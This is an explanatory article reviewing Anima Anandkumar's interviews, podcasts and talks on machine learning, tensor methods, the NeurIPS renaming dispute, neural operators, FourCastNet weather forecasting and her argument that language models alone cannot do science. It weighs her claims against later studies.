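# Anima Anandkumar's interviews, podcasts and talks on where AI is going

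## 2018–2022: the first podcasts, the three ingredients of AI, and diversity in the field

Anima Anandkumar is a computer scientist who grew up in Mysore, India. She is Bren Professor of Computing and Mathematical Sciences at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and a co-founder of the start-up Accelerated Understanding. Her field is machine learning, the branch of AI in which a computer learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Much of her work applies it to physics, weather and other sciences. She has also explained and argued about the field in many podcasts, press interviews and talks.

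Anandkumar finished a degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras in 2004 and a doctorate at Cornell in 2009, according to the biography in *NeurIPS and AI Research with Anima Anandkumar*, a late November 2018 episode of Google Cloud's GCP Podcast. After a year at MIT, she taught at the University of California, Irvine, until 2017. From 2016 to 2018 she was a principal scientist at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business. In the autumn of 2018 she kept her Caltech chair and also became director of machine learning research at NVIDIA, which makes the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train most large AI systems.

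Most of what she discusses depends on neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a grid of adjustable numbers, called weights, and passes the result on. Anandkumar uses the standard example of image recognition in *Role of Tensors in Machine Learning*, her slides for a 2019 NVIDIA conference. The network takes a picture and outputs one probability for "cat" and another for "dog". It learns from examples called training data, in this case about 14 million images, each labeled with what it shows. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's answer with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A language model is an AI system that learns mainly from text and produces text, code and plans. A foundation model is a large model that developers train broadly and then use for many tasks.

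Anandkumar's podcast appearances go back at least to 2015, with O'Reilly's *The tensor renaissance in data science*. TWIML's *Tensor Operations for Machine Learning with Anima Anandkumar* (2018), episode 142 of the TWIML AI Podcast, came out on 23 May 2018 and covered sorting documents by topic and building the same mathematics into neural networks. She returned on 27 December for episode 215, *AI Rewind 2018* (2018), a review of the year that covered inclusivity and diversity as well as technical trends. Changelog's *Growing up to become a world-class AI expert* (2019), an episode of the podcast Practical AI, covered her childhood and career. She appeared on NVIDIA's podcast in December 2020, when her teams had seven papers at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference. The fullest statements of her technical views from these years are SuperDataScience's *Machine Learning at NVIDIA* (2021)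 and a 2022 interview with the Carnegie Council, which focuses on ethics in international affairs.

### The trinity of AI

Anandkumar attributes progress in AI to data, algorithms and computing infrastructure, which she calls the trinity of AI. She told the Carnegie Council that intelligence is the ability to learn from experience and adapt. Learning needs data, or some prior knowledge in its place, an algorithm to learn from it, and computation to run the algorithm.

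The ingredient in short supply depends on the task. Hospitals have too little data, or face limits on sharing it. Nobody has a true picture of a black hole to train on. A robot that could handle any kitchen task might need more computing power than today's largest clusters offer, while a battery-powered sensor can run only a small model. Anandkumar advised designing the algorithm around the shortage. The trinity is a useful checklist for this, but it doesn't predict where the next gain will come from.

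She also used the three ingredients to explain the history of AI. She told SuperDataScience that neural networks had existed for decades, and that what changed in the 2010s was the arrival of GPUs and web-scale data, notably the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures. She added that the deep learning revolution would not have happened without NVIDIA's GPUs. She worked for NVIDIA at the time. The chips certainly mattered, since AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom, ran on two of them. But other hardware might have done the job a few years later, and Google has since trained leading models on its own chips.

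Anandkumar most often described data as the bottleneck, and labels are the expensive part because people have to supply them. Finkle (2020), in *Behind the Scenes at NeurIPS with NVIDIA and CalTech's Anima Anandkumar*, reports that she saw the move from supervised learning, which uses labels, to unsupervised and self-supervised learning as the key to next-generation AI. In self-supervised learning, the program creates its own training tasks. For example, it might alter a photograph while keeping the object recognisable, then train the network to treat both versions alike. Her model for this was babies, who learn to tell foreground from background by moving their heads and seeing objects hide one another, without anyone naming anything.

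She was right about this. Language models learn chiefly by predicting the next word, and the text itself supplies the correct word. But others were already pursuing this approach by December 2020. OpenAI had published GPT-3, a large language model trained this way. Developers later brought human judgement back by tuning their models on people's ratings of the models' answers.

### Tensor methods

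Before neural networks became dominant, Anandkumar worked mainly on finding the topics in millions of unlabelled news articles. An article can have several topics, so sorting each one into a single group does not work. Principal component analysis, a common tool, uses only relationships between pairs, such as how often two words occur in the same document, and she thought this was not enough.

A document that contains the word "apple" many times may be about fruit or about a company. Anandkumar told SuperDataScience that adding "orange" does not settle the matter, because Orange is a company too, but that if "banana" and "grapefruit" also appear, one can be confident the document is about fruit. She later told the Carnegie Council that "apple" with "orange" already makes fruit more likely, and that further words make it more likely still. The second version is the better description, since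 the evidence builds up gradually.

Neither version fully explains why to count triplets, because one could also add up the evidence from the pairs apple–orange, apple–banana and orange–banana. A made-up example with two collections of four documents each shows why pairs are not enough. In collection A, one document has all three words and the other three have a different single word each. In collection B, three documents have a different pair of words each, and the fourth has none of the words. In both collections, every word occurs in two documents and every pair in exactly one, so the tables of pairs are identical, but the triplet count is one in A and zero in B.

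A table of pairs is a matrix, with rows and columns. A table of triplets is a tensor, which one can picture as a cube of numbers, and the word also covers arrays with more dimensions. In the simplest model each document has one topic. Let *w*ᵢ be the share of documents on topic *i*, and *μ*ᵢ the list of word probabilities for that topic. The expected tables are then

pairs: M₂ = Σ *w*ᵢ *μ*ᵢ ⊗ *μ*ᵢ

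triplets: M₃ = Σ *w*ᵢ *μ*ᵢ ⊗ *μ*ᵢ ⊗ *μ*ᵢ

where ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one list by every entry of the next. The task is to work backwards from the table to the topics. M₂ generally does not allow it, because one can rotate the weighted topic lists into a different set of topics that gives exactly the same table. M₃ has only one solution, provided that no topic's word list is a weighted combination of the others. Documents with mixed topics need correction terms, but the principle carries over.

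The drawback is the cube's size, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million ordered pairs and a trillion ordered triplets. Anandkumar contributed algorithms, with mathematical guarantees, that recover the topics without writing out the cube, and at Amazon she helped build them into a commercial topic-detection tool. In an August 2022 interview, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Researcher Giving Her Field Its Bitter Medicine*, she recalled finding a 1927 paper that had already proposed tensor operations for analysing forms of intelligence, long before the computers or data to run them existed.

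Her larger ambition was to rebuild neural networks this way. An image network holds its intermediate results in three dimensions, then usually flattens them into one long list for the final layers. Her group kept the three dimensions, and she told the GCP Podcast that this saved more than 65% in those layers at the same accuracy. She hoped for entirely new architectures, but that has not happened on any large scale. Today's language models still run mostly on matrix multiplication, and they easily distinguish Apple the company from the fruit. They can do this because a stack of layers with non-linear steps in between can capture relationships among many words, even where each weight grid is an ordinary matrix. Her remark to Quanta Magazine that with matrix methods "you can't learn at all" fits topic-finding from pair counts but is wrong about machine learning in general.

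### General intelligence

At 57:19 in the SuperDataScience recording, the host, Jon Krohn, brought up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and suggested that Anandkumar's work was a step towards it. "Absolutely," she answered, and said the aim was to build strong foundations and check carefully how far a system can generalise, that is, handle cases unlike its training data. She did not say when AGI might arrive or whether it would be good or dangerous.

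Science appealed to her as a testing ground because one can check the answers, such as whether a molecule has the properties of a drug or whether a simulated fluid behaves physically. For visual reasoning she pointed to Bongard-LOGO, a benchmark from her team. It updates a classic type of puzzle in which a person has to work out an unstated rule from a few pictures that follow it and a few that break it. This comes naturally to people but was hard for the AI systems of the time. She wanted tests of that kind so that a system could not get a good score just by fitting the examples.

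She was similarly cautious about what she called intelligent. She told the Carnegie Council that Boston Dynamics' back-flipping robots did not qualify, because engineers had planned the moves beforehand, and that the chess computer Deep Blue did not either, because it won by brute search. In her view, making an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen would be better evidence. Her standard is defensible but strict, and it excludes planning by search, which many researchers count as intelligence.

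### Her case for diversity

Anandkumar complained that the field had too few women and drove out many of those who joined. On the GCP Podcast she blamed a "gold rush". Conferences that once drew 700 or 800 people had grown tenfold, companies came to recruit, and their parties began to crowd out the science. One hedge fund handed out T-shirts with a crude pun on a conference's name. Tickets went to whoever clicked first, which she thought favoured established people with travel budgets. She also described smaller slights. At her first conference, a senior professor whose work she admired passed her on to his female student, on the grounds that two women would get along better.

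Anandkumar told the Carnegie Council that diversity matters to the technology itself because "one-dimensional thinking" cannot solve AI, and she gave social media as an example of a product whose design shows how alike its designers are. In the same interview she described face-recognition systems that, with high confidence, misgendered Black women or matched members of Congress to criminals. Those failures are real, but she attributed them to limited training data and a training method that rewards overconfidence. A more diverse team might notice such gaps sooner, but she cited no study showing that it does, so the case for diversity is stronger when it rests on fairness to the people concerned than on better products.

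She asked conferences for a code of conduct with real penalties and for fairer access than first come, first served. *What's in a name?* (Witten, Fertig and colleagues, 2018), a short paper she co-wrote, added requests for childcare and for money for satellite meetings such as Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. She asked less of employers, mainly that they keep recruiting separate from scientific exchange. She denied that Caltech sets different admissions standards for different groups and said it tries to assess the whole person.

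### The renaming of NeurIPS

The conference on the T-shirts was Neural Information Processing Systems, which was abbreviated as NIPS until 2018. The word is slang for nipples and a slur against Japanese people. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University wrote to the board in March 2018 to ask for a new name, and the board then polled people who had attended in the previous five years. According to The Register's *Top AI conference NIPS won't change its name amid growing protest* (2018), 2,270 of 23,300 people replied, with men opposing a change by 55% to 28% and women favouring one by 44% to 40%. In October the board announced that it would keep the name.

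Anandkumar started her petition, *#ProtestNIPS*, on 24 October, and it gathered 2,052 supporters. She was responding to a decision the board had already made, as Gizmodo Australia reported at the time; Quanta Magazine wrongly says that the board rejected her petition that October. The campaign had begun before she joined it, and she called herself "really late to the party". She credits the Johns Hopkins letter for most of the petition's text and the statistician Daniela Witten for the criticism of the survey in a postscript to the petition.

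She brought the campaign to more people. According to Synced (2018), the signatories included Jeff Dean, then Google's AI chief, and one sponsor, Recursion Pharma, withdrew its support over the name. Gizmodo's *'NIPS' AI Conference Changes Name Following Protests Over Gross Acronym* (2018) reported that the board adopted the name NeurIPS on 16 November. The board came under so much pressure in those three weeks that nobody can say how much she influenced the decision.

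The board had objected that the poll showed no consensus and that practical measures would do more good than a new name. Anandkumar replied that a majority should not settle a question that hurts a minority, and that the poll had missed the women who stayed away. Witten and colleagues argued that the board could do both. The complaint about sampling is sound, but the women who did reply were nearly evenly split, with 74 strongly for a change and 76 strongly against, which makes the campaign's case harder. One of them told the board that even considering a change treated her "as a woman first and a scientist second". Witten and colleagues answer that a person's sense of exclusion should weigh more than another's preference for the old name. This is a reasonable moral judgement, but they present it as a correction to faulty statistics.

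Others thought the effort was misplaced. Ariel Herbert-Voss, a Harvard doctoral student, told The Register that the things that would make a difference were a code of conduct, childcare and travel grants. Anandkumar also wanted a stronger code, and she replied to the point about symbolism that a new name costs nothing, so it is a good place to start.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objected to the principle in *NIPS vs. NeurIPS*, a December 2019 guest post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. He argued that "nip is not a sexual word", that the society should condemn people who make demeaning puns instead of giving up an innocent acronym to them, and that the change insults women by treating them as delicate. Anandkumar's general answer, which she gave to the Carnegie Council in 2022, was that the name had become "an avenue for harassment". Pinker's appeal to the dictionary does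 not answer this, since the T-shirts existed regardless of the word's definition. His advice to punish the conduct is harder to dismiss, but it was compatible with a new acronym, and the conference adopted a code of conduct the same year it changed the name.

Anandkumar described abuse on Reddit and Twitter during the quarrel, and said that senior men had told students not to sign. A doctoral student gave The Register a similar account. Aaronson, who had no objection to the new name, wrote that researchers on the other side had told him they could not speak without risking their careers. These private reports don't show how common either experience was. The argument resumed in December 2020, when GeekWire reported a long Twitter exchange between Anandkumar and Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington.

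She continued to discuss diversity in both of her 2022 interviews. She told the Carnegie Council that social media amplifies extreme views, and that she had found it more effective to talk to people directly and to support programmes such as WAVE, which brings students from under-represented groups to Caltech for summer research. She told Quanta Magazine about women in the field who feel "like islands" and don't even know what their colleagues earn, and said they need mentors from outside their own groups.

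## 2023–2024: neural operators as her answer to language models

In the two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Anandkumar came to argue in response that language models work with text, and that science also needs models that have learned physics. She proposed neural operators for this purpose. These are neural networks that map one continuous function to another, so the same trained weights can run on grids of different resolution.

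In January 2023, on the TWIML AI podcast episode *How LLMs and Generative AI are Revolutionizing AI for Science* (2023), Anandkumar treated language models and image generators as part of a broad advance, along with protein folding, weather models and neural operators. By August she was setting the first two apart. On ACM ByteCast (2023), a podcast of the Association for Computing Machinery, she said that ChatGPT and the image generators were impressive but "still in the creative realm". An image model, for example, might draw a fashionable shoe that hurts to wear. She said "we cannot escape physics" and used climate as her main example, because nobody has data from the future and a model has to extrapolate beyond its training data.

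She used to say that Boston Dynamics' back-flipping robots had neither a dog's agility nor its ability to pick up new tasks. In the same ACM ByteCast interview, she said "that story is fast changing". Her team's new model could follow commands that mixed words and pictures, such as an instruction to rearrange chess pieces to match a photograph, and could do tasks it had not trained on. Moving objects around a table is a poor test of agility, but she was right to drop the comparison once robots had begun to generalise.

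Anandkumar put the contrast most bluntly in her 2024 TED talk, where she said language models may help with ideas but "cannot attack the hard part of science, which is simulating the necessary physics". TEDxTallinn uses the line to introduce *AI that connects the digital and physical worlds*. In Shaastra's *Teaching physics to AI* (2024), an interview with the magazine of her old university, she said a language model can explain tennis but can't play it, gets tomorrow's weather from an app, and offers interesting designs for an aircraft wing that probably won't fly. The weather example is weak, since a meteorologist can't compute a forecast in her head either and has to run a program. The wing is a better example because a plausible design and a correct one can look the same on paper.

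Her alternative was a foundation model for physics. She told Shaastra that her team had already built one about the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The team had trained it on fluid flow, heat transfer and waves together, and it did better than models trained on only one of them.

### How a neural operator works

Anandkumar called the invention "more of an accident". She had asked two applied mathematicians, Andrew Stuart and Kaushik Bhattacharya, for a general way to describe physical phenomena. Their answer was the partial differential equation (PDE), which describes how a quantity changes across space and time.

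The simplest PDEs are linear, meaning that if you double the input, the solution doubles too. The solution is then an integral of the input *v* against a function *k*, called the kernel:

(K*v*)(*x*) = ∫ *k*(*x*, *y*) *v*(*y*) d*y*

The kernel gives the effect at point *x* of a unit of input at point *y*. For example, if the input is the load on a stretched string fixed at positions 0 and 1, *v*(*y*) is the load at *y*, and *k*(*x*, *y*) is how far the string sags at *x* under a unit load at *y*. In suitable units, *k* is *x*(1 − *y*) when *x* is to the left of *y* and *y*(1 − *x*) otherwise. Adding up the effects of a uniform load of 1 gives a sag of 1/8 in the middle.

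For most real problems nobody can write the kernel down, so the network has to learn it from solved examples. Computing the integral at every point is also slow. But if the kernel depends only on the difference *x* − *y*, there is a shortcut. The Fourier transform splits a function into waves, and in that form the integral becomes a multiplication, one wave at a time. Li, Kovachki and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations*, with Anandkumar as the last of seven authors, made those multipliers the weights to be learned. One layer of their network is

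*v*ₙₑₓₜ(*x*) = σ( W*v*(*x*) + ℱ⁻¹(R · ℱ*v*)(*x*) )

where

- *v*(*x*) is the list of numbers that the layer receives for position *x*, and *v*ₙₑₓₜ(*x*) is the list it passes on;
- ℱ is the Fourier transform, which gives the strength and position of each wave in *v*, and ℱ⁻¹ turns the waves back into a function;
- R holds a learned grid of weights for each of the lowest frequencies, and the higher ones drop out at this step;
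- W is another learned grid of weights, which acts on each position separately;
- σ is a fixed non-linear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

A small network prepares the input, four of these layers process it, and another small network produces the answer. Without σ, the stack would be equivalent to a single linear operation and could not handle non-linear PDEs such as those for turbulent flow.

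Suppose the training data have 64 evenly spaced points, R covers the 12 lowest frequencies (waves with 0 to 11 cycles across the string), and R multiplies the three-cycle wave by 0.5. On a grid of 256 points, the wave still has three cycles, so the same 0.5 applies, and ℱ⁻¹ draws the halved wave at 256 positions instead of 64. W and σ work on one point at a time, so they don't depend on the number of points either, and nothing needs retraining. An ordinary fully connected layer for 64 points has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights and no place for a 65th input. A filter that looks at three neighbouring points would run on the finer grid, but those points would span a quarter of the distance, so the filter would be measuring something else.

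AIhub's *Interview with AAAI Fellow Anima Anandkumar* (2024) calls her the inventor of neural operators. She later said, more fairly, that she led the team that invented them, but Li and colleagues cite several other groups that were also learning maps between functions at about the same time.

### Resolution and the picture that stays sharp

Anandkumar likes to compare ordinary networks to raster images, which store a fixed number of pixels and blur when enlarged. She told AIhub that neural operators are like vector graphics, which store shapes as continuous functions and stay sharp. A neural operator can give an answer at any point, as the comparison suggests, but the comparison is misleading about sharpness. A vector file stays sharp because it contains the exact curve, whereas a network trained on 64 points had no finer data to learn from.

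Li and colleagues trained their model on a 64 × 64 grid, ran it with the same weights on a 256 × 256 grid, and reported success at what they called zero-shot super-resolution, meaning accuracy on a finer grid without further training. Five years later, in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested the same design on three standard equations and found it unreliable on both finer and coarser grids. The error varied across grids by a factor of 10 for the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and by a factor of 2 for the simpler Burgers' equation.

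They attribute the errors to aliasing. When sampled at 64 points, a wave with 40 cycles looks identical to one with 24, so a network trained at that resolution learns to treat fine detail as coarser detail. At 256 points the two waves are distinguishable, and what the network learned gives wrong answers.

Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, proved that no method can guarantee it. They constructed a simple linear problem that a learner can solve perfectly on the training grid from a single example. On a grid *m* times finer, every method has a mean squared error of at least (*a*²/4)(1 − 1/*m*), where *a* is the smallest size the input can take. Going from 64 points to 256, for example, makes *m* equal to 4 and the bound 3*a*²/16. More data doesn't lower the bound, because the training data contain no information about what happens between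 the grid points. Subedi and Tewari also show that accuracy does carry over to finer grids if the solutions are smooth enough, since their values between the points then can't differ much from those at the points. Many equations for heat and diffusion have such solutions. Small eddies and sharp fronts are harder, and these are the details Anandkumar says one needs neural operators for.

Her group knew of the problem. Subedi and Tewari note that a 2024 paper from the group found that Fourier neural operators fail at frequencies absent from the training data, and proposed adding physics to fix this. In her 2026 essay *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, Anandkumar still writes of "super-resolution that goes beyond training data". But the method she describes there is more modest. The model trains first on coarse simulations, which need little compute, and then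 on a few fine ones, with physics constraints. Sakarvadia and colleagues recommend much the same mixture of grids, without the physics. So one set of weights can work at several resolutions, provided the model has trained on several.

### Adding the physics

Physics-informed learning means training a model on data while also penalising or ruling out outputs that break known physical laws. In the penalty version, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

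(1 − *w*) × data error + *w* × physics error

where *w* sets the balance. The physics error measures how far the output is from satisfying the equation. For the string, one would work out the load implied by the predicted shape and compare it with the actual load. This needs no solved example, so one can check it on a finer grid than the data have.

The older physics-informed neural networks learn from the physics error alone, and each problem requires training a new network. Anandkumar concedes that this training often fails and that the networks are typically no faster than ordinary solvers. Her version learns from solved examples as well as the physics error, and it solves a family of problems after one round of training.

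The evidence for the penalty is mixed at best. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried values of *w* from 0 to 0.5. The model always did best at 0 and got worse as the weight on physics increased, perhaps because the combined target is harder to optimise. This is evidence against the penalty as a way to fix resolution errors, but it is weaker evidence against using it where solved examples are scarce, which is where Anandkumar most wants to use physics.

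Anandkumar has had more success building constraints into a model's design. An ordinary Fourier layer treats a world map as a rectangle, which distorts the poles. Later versions of FourCastNet, her team's weather model, instead use waves defined on a sphere, and she credits this with keeping forecasts stable over months or years of simulated time.

### A million times faster than what?

Anandkumar told ACM ByteCast that neural operators were about 45,000 times faster than existing methods for modeling weather and 700,000 times faster for modeling carbon dioxide stored underground. A year later, she put the carbon dioxide figure at "about a million" in an interview with AIhub.

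Such ratios can mislead, because a conventional solver also runs faster if one accepts a rougher answer. A fair test compares the two methods at equal accuracy and uses a good solver. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) checked 76 articles that claimed to beat standard methods on fluid-related PDEs and found the comparison unfair in 60. The most cited of these was the Fourier neural operator paper, which claimed a speedup of up to a thousandfold. When McGreivy and Hakim replaced the original solver with one at least a hundred times faster, the neural operator still won, unlike most of the methods they re-ran, but it was at most ten times faster.

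Training time matters as well. Li and colleagues wanted to infer the starting state of a fluid from a few later measurements, which took 30,000 simulations. The conventional solver needed 2.2 seconds for each, or 18 hours in all. The neural operator needed 0.005 seconds for each, or two and a half minutes in all, after 12 hours of generating data and training. It saves about a third of the time on the first problem and nearly all of it on every later one. Neural operators therefore make most sense where somebody has to solve the same kind of equation thousands of times.

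Her most striking example is plasma. A fusion reactor confines very hot gas, which can suddenly become unstable and damage the machine. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, a 2024 interview for a fellowship programme that funds her, she described a model that learns from the reactor's cameras and predicts such disruptions in real time, "a million times faster than numerical methods". Her essay cites a plasma study whose first author is Vignesh Gopakumar. McGreivy and Hakim list a plasma article by Gopakumar and colleagues that makes the same millionfold claim, and they judge the comparison unfair because the model and the numerical method were not equally accurate. Speed does matter, since a warning has to come before the disruption. But she didn't say how many disruptions the model catches or how often it raises a false alarm, which a reactor's operators would also want to know.

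### The catheter

The catheter project makes a better case for neural operators because it ended in a physical test. Bacteria swim up the inside of a catheter into the body, keeping close to the wall, where the fluid moves slowly. Anandkumar's collaborators at Caltech thought of putting triangular ridges on the wall to create small vortices that would push the bacteria back. "The idea was entirely theirs," she told AI2050.

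They couldn't work out the best shape, since a small change in the triangle can change the contamination a great deal. Her students trained a neural operator to predict the flow and the movement of the bacteria for any shape. Such a model is differentiable, so one can calculate how each small change to the ridge would alter the result and keep adjusting in the direction that helps. The team 3D-printed the resulting shape, and in the laboratory it cut bacterial contamination a hundredfold.

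One round of printing and testing replaced the usual trial and error. Anandkumar gives no figure for a triangle chosen by hand, so it is less clear how much of the hundredfold reduction in bacteria came from the optimisation. The reduction was also measured in a laboratory, and infections in patients may not fall by as much.

### FourCastNet and the storms it had not seen

*FourCastNet* (2022) introduced the weather model, which had a grid spacing of 0.25°, about 28 kilometres at the equator, and produced a week's forecast in under two seconds. At short range it matched the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on large-scale variables and did better on small-scale ones such as rain. Anandkumar told AIhub that it was the first fully AI-based weather model. In her essay she calls it the first high-resolution one, which is easier to defend because others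 had already built coarser models. It runs on a gaming computer, as she says, but it needs an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which weather agencies produce with physics-based systems.

Anandkumar says the training set has about 50,000 samples, which she calls "minuscule" compared with the text that language models learn from. That count understates the amount of data, because each sample is a map of the whole globe with about a million grid points. The full set therefore contains about 50 billion numbers for each variable, although maps six hours apart have a lot in common.

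Anandkumar suggests that a model can learn about hurricanes from so few maps because a hurricane has a distinctive physical signature, warm ocean air rising into the storm. She told AI2050 that AI models predicted the path of Hurricane Lee in 2023 three to four days before conventional models did, and that FourCastNet's forecasts for Hurricane Beryl in 2024 were less uncertain and more accurate. In the essay, she adds that a few successes with hurricanes don't prove anything definitively.

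In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled test on the original version of FourCastNet. Two of them had helped to write the 2022 paper. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the training data. They retrained the model on weather from 1979 to 2015 with every cyclone of Category 3 or above removed, then gave it 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. It could not forecast storms stronger than those it had trained on, which shows a limit of Anandkumar's idea of a signature. When they removed the strong storms from only one region, the model showed some ability to apply what it had learned from strong storms in other regions, which fits her idea.

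In the essay, she replies that extrapolation is "not boundless" and that "some AI weather models" cannot forecast gray swans. She cites the study but doesn't mention that the model in it was FourCastNet. She proposes physics-informed AI as the remedy, yet a page earlier she calls today's AI weather models "already physics-informed" because their training data, a reconstruction of past weather called ERA5, combine observations with a physical model. The FourCastNet model that failed was trained on ERA5. Adding more physics might help, but she cites no test in which doing so enabled a weather model to predict storms beyond its training range.

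FourCastNet 3, from 2025, produces an ensemble, a set of many possible forecasts that can be used to estimate probabilities. Anandkumar writes that it surpasses both traditional and AI models in medium-range skill, speed and stability. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared it with rivals on 106 tropical cyclones from 2021 to 2023. It located the storm better than the European physics-based ensemble in 58% of cases, but Google DeepMind's GenCast located the storm better than FourCastNet 3 in 62%. Averaged over the globe, the two AI models were about equal, and FourCastNet 3 was closer on peak winds for the first six days.

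### Weather forecasting in 2026

AI ensembles now beat the leading physics-based ensemble on most measures, including many extremes. Chalumeau and colleagues found that in the 2025 season FGN, a newer Google model, located the storm better in about 90% of cases but still underestimated the winds.

Earlier in 2026, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues) found that AI models underestimated records. But those models each gave a single forecast and were trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out the peaks. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test for heat with ensembles. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records of 2022 were hotter than every member of the European ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for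 the two AI ensembles. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's lead persists well past the old records for heat and cold but shrinks for wind.

These heat and wind studies don't overturn the gray swan result. A record for one place may resemble training data from another, and Sun and colleagues had found that kind of transfer promising. Forecasting a storm stronger than any in the training data, from any region, is harder, and the studies did not test it.

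The recent results also sit awkwardly with Anandkumar's remark to AIhub that a coarse view of a hurricane is not enough to predict how it develops. WeatherNext Cyclones, the model in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, is a day or more ahead of the leading operational models on track, intensity and size, though its inputs are far coarser than those of the regional models it beats. U-Cast, one of the four AI systems that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested, uses a standard image network on a grid six times coarser than FourCastNet's. Anandkumar's team did a great deal to convince meteorologists that AI could forecast the weather, but AI can do this very well without a neural operator.

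## 2025–2026: her case that language models alone cannot do science

Anandkumar's broader case for AI trained on physics is about the cost of experiments and doesn't depend on neural operators being the best design. Her fullest written version is a 2026 essay in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. She has made much the same case in interviews and talks, most recently at the Hindustan Times Leadership Summit in November 2026.

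### The argument

In the essay, Anandkumar reasons in four steps:

1. Scientists have plenty of ideas. What holds them back is the time and money it takes to test an idea in the physical world.
2. Language models produce more ideas, drawn from text. This includes "AI scientists", which are systems, usually built on language models, that propose hypotheses and plan experiments.
3. Discovery is like looking for a needle in a haystack, and untested ideas make the haystack bigger.
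4. AI will therefore help most by simulating physics well enough for scientists to skip many of the experiments.

She adds that a simulator trained only on data won't be enough. Discovery means going beyond known examples, where such models tend to be wrong and overconfident, so she wants physical laws built in.

The essay credits language models with gold-medal results in mathematics contests, a change in how people write software, and some success in predicting chemical syntheses and finding new uses for old drugs. She calls them part of the process but "not the complete answer". She told AIhub more bluntly that language models can't replace experiments because "they have no physical grounding". In a 2025 interview, New India Abroad's *Indian American professor Anima Anandkumar on developing AI for new scientific discoveries*, she said that a rocket designed by ChatGPT would very likely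 not work. By October 2026, in Business Standard's *Anima Anandkumar bets on physical AI to solve science's hardest problems* (2026), she was also stressing that simulation gives "directional feedback", meaning that it shows how to improve a design as well as whether the design works.

The first step is plausible for drugs, materials and aircraft, where a single test can be slow and expensive. But she offers no measurement of it, and it can't hold for every science, since pure mathematics has no experiments. The haystack comparison is also hard to reconcile with it. If scientists have to search a haystack, good ideas are scarce even though ideas in general are not, and a source of better ideas would also reduce the number of experiments needed.

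### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 candidate materials, of which 10 are good, and can test 50. A simulator that passes 90% of the good candidates and rejects 95% of the bad ones would leave 9 good and about 50 bad, and the laboratory would pick its 50 from those. Suppose instead that a language model proposes 50 candidates and 10% of them are good.

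| How the laboratory picks its 50 tests | Good materials it can expect to find |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.5 |
| From the candidates that the simulator passes | 7.7 |
| From the language model's proposals | 5 |
| From the language model's proposals, after the simulator has filtered them | 33 |

The last row assumes that 10% of the language model's proposals would still be good if it made about 370, some of them from outside the original thousand. It would then propose 37 good materials and 333 bad ones, and the simulator would pass 33 of the good ones and 17 of the bad ones.

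The simulator beats the language model here only because it rejects so many bad candidates. If it rejected 80% of them, the laboratory would find about two good materials. It would need to reject about 92% to match the language model.

If a language model adds 9,000 ideas to this example and all of them are bad, random testing finds an average of 0.05 good materials, and testing the simulator's picks finds 0.9. If one in a hundred of the new ideas is good, as in the original set, the results don't change. Her third step therefore holds only if the language model's ideas are worse than the ones scientists already have. If they are better, scientists need fewer experiments to find a good material.

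### Whether language models choose better experiments

Anandkumar writes that an AI system that designs experiments "just increases the effort required" unless one knows which ideas work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) provides some evidence against this. It found that a language model chose AI research experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts.

In the example's terms, that is a higher hit rate without a physics simulator. But these experiments run on computers and return clean results quickly, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about AI research. A laboratory that waits weeks for a noisy measurement gives a model much less information.

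Some evidence comes from laboratories too. Anandkumar cites *Robin* (2025) as one success. In it, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues used language-model agents to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The agents proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and suggested drugs that might do this. People ran the tests, and the agents analysed the results and planned the next round. The agents arrived at ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which increased the clearing in cultured cells. One success doesn't establish how often the system will succeed, and a result in cultured cells is a long way from a treatment. Still, the system narrowed a large number of possible drugs to a short list containing one that worked in those cells.

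A physics simulator would have helped little with that problem, because nobody can yet compute from physical laws how a living cell will respond to a drug. Her argument is strongest where known equations determine the outcome that matters, as with fluid moving through her team's catheter.

Language models can also run simulators. Today's agents write code and operate other programs, so an agent that proposes an aircraft wing can send the design to a flow solver, read the result and revise the shape. Anandkumar is right that text alone won't show whether the wing flies, but a language model can use the simulator as a tool. The last row of the table suggests that the two together do far better than either alone.

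### What a simulator can replace

The essay's example of a disappointing AI discovery is Google DeepMind's 2023 announcement of 2.2 million new crystal structures. Anandkumar notes that many of the materials later failed to function as predicted. But DeepMind's system, GNoME, was not a language model. DeepMind trained it on quantum-mechanical calculations of crystal stability and used more such calculations to check the candidates, which is much closer to her remedy than to a chatbot. The calculations did not establish whether a chemist could make a material or whether it would be useful, so those questions still required experiments.

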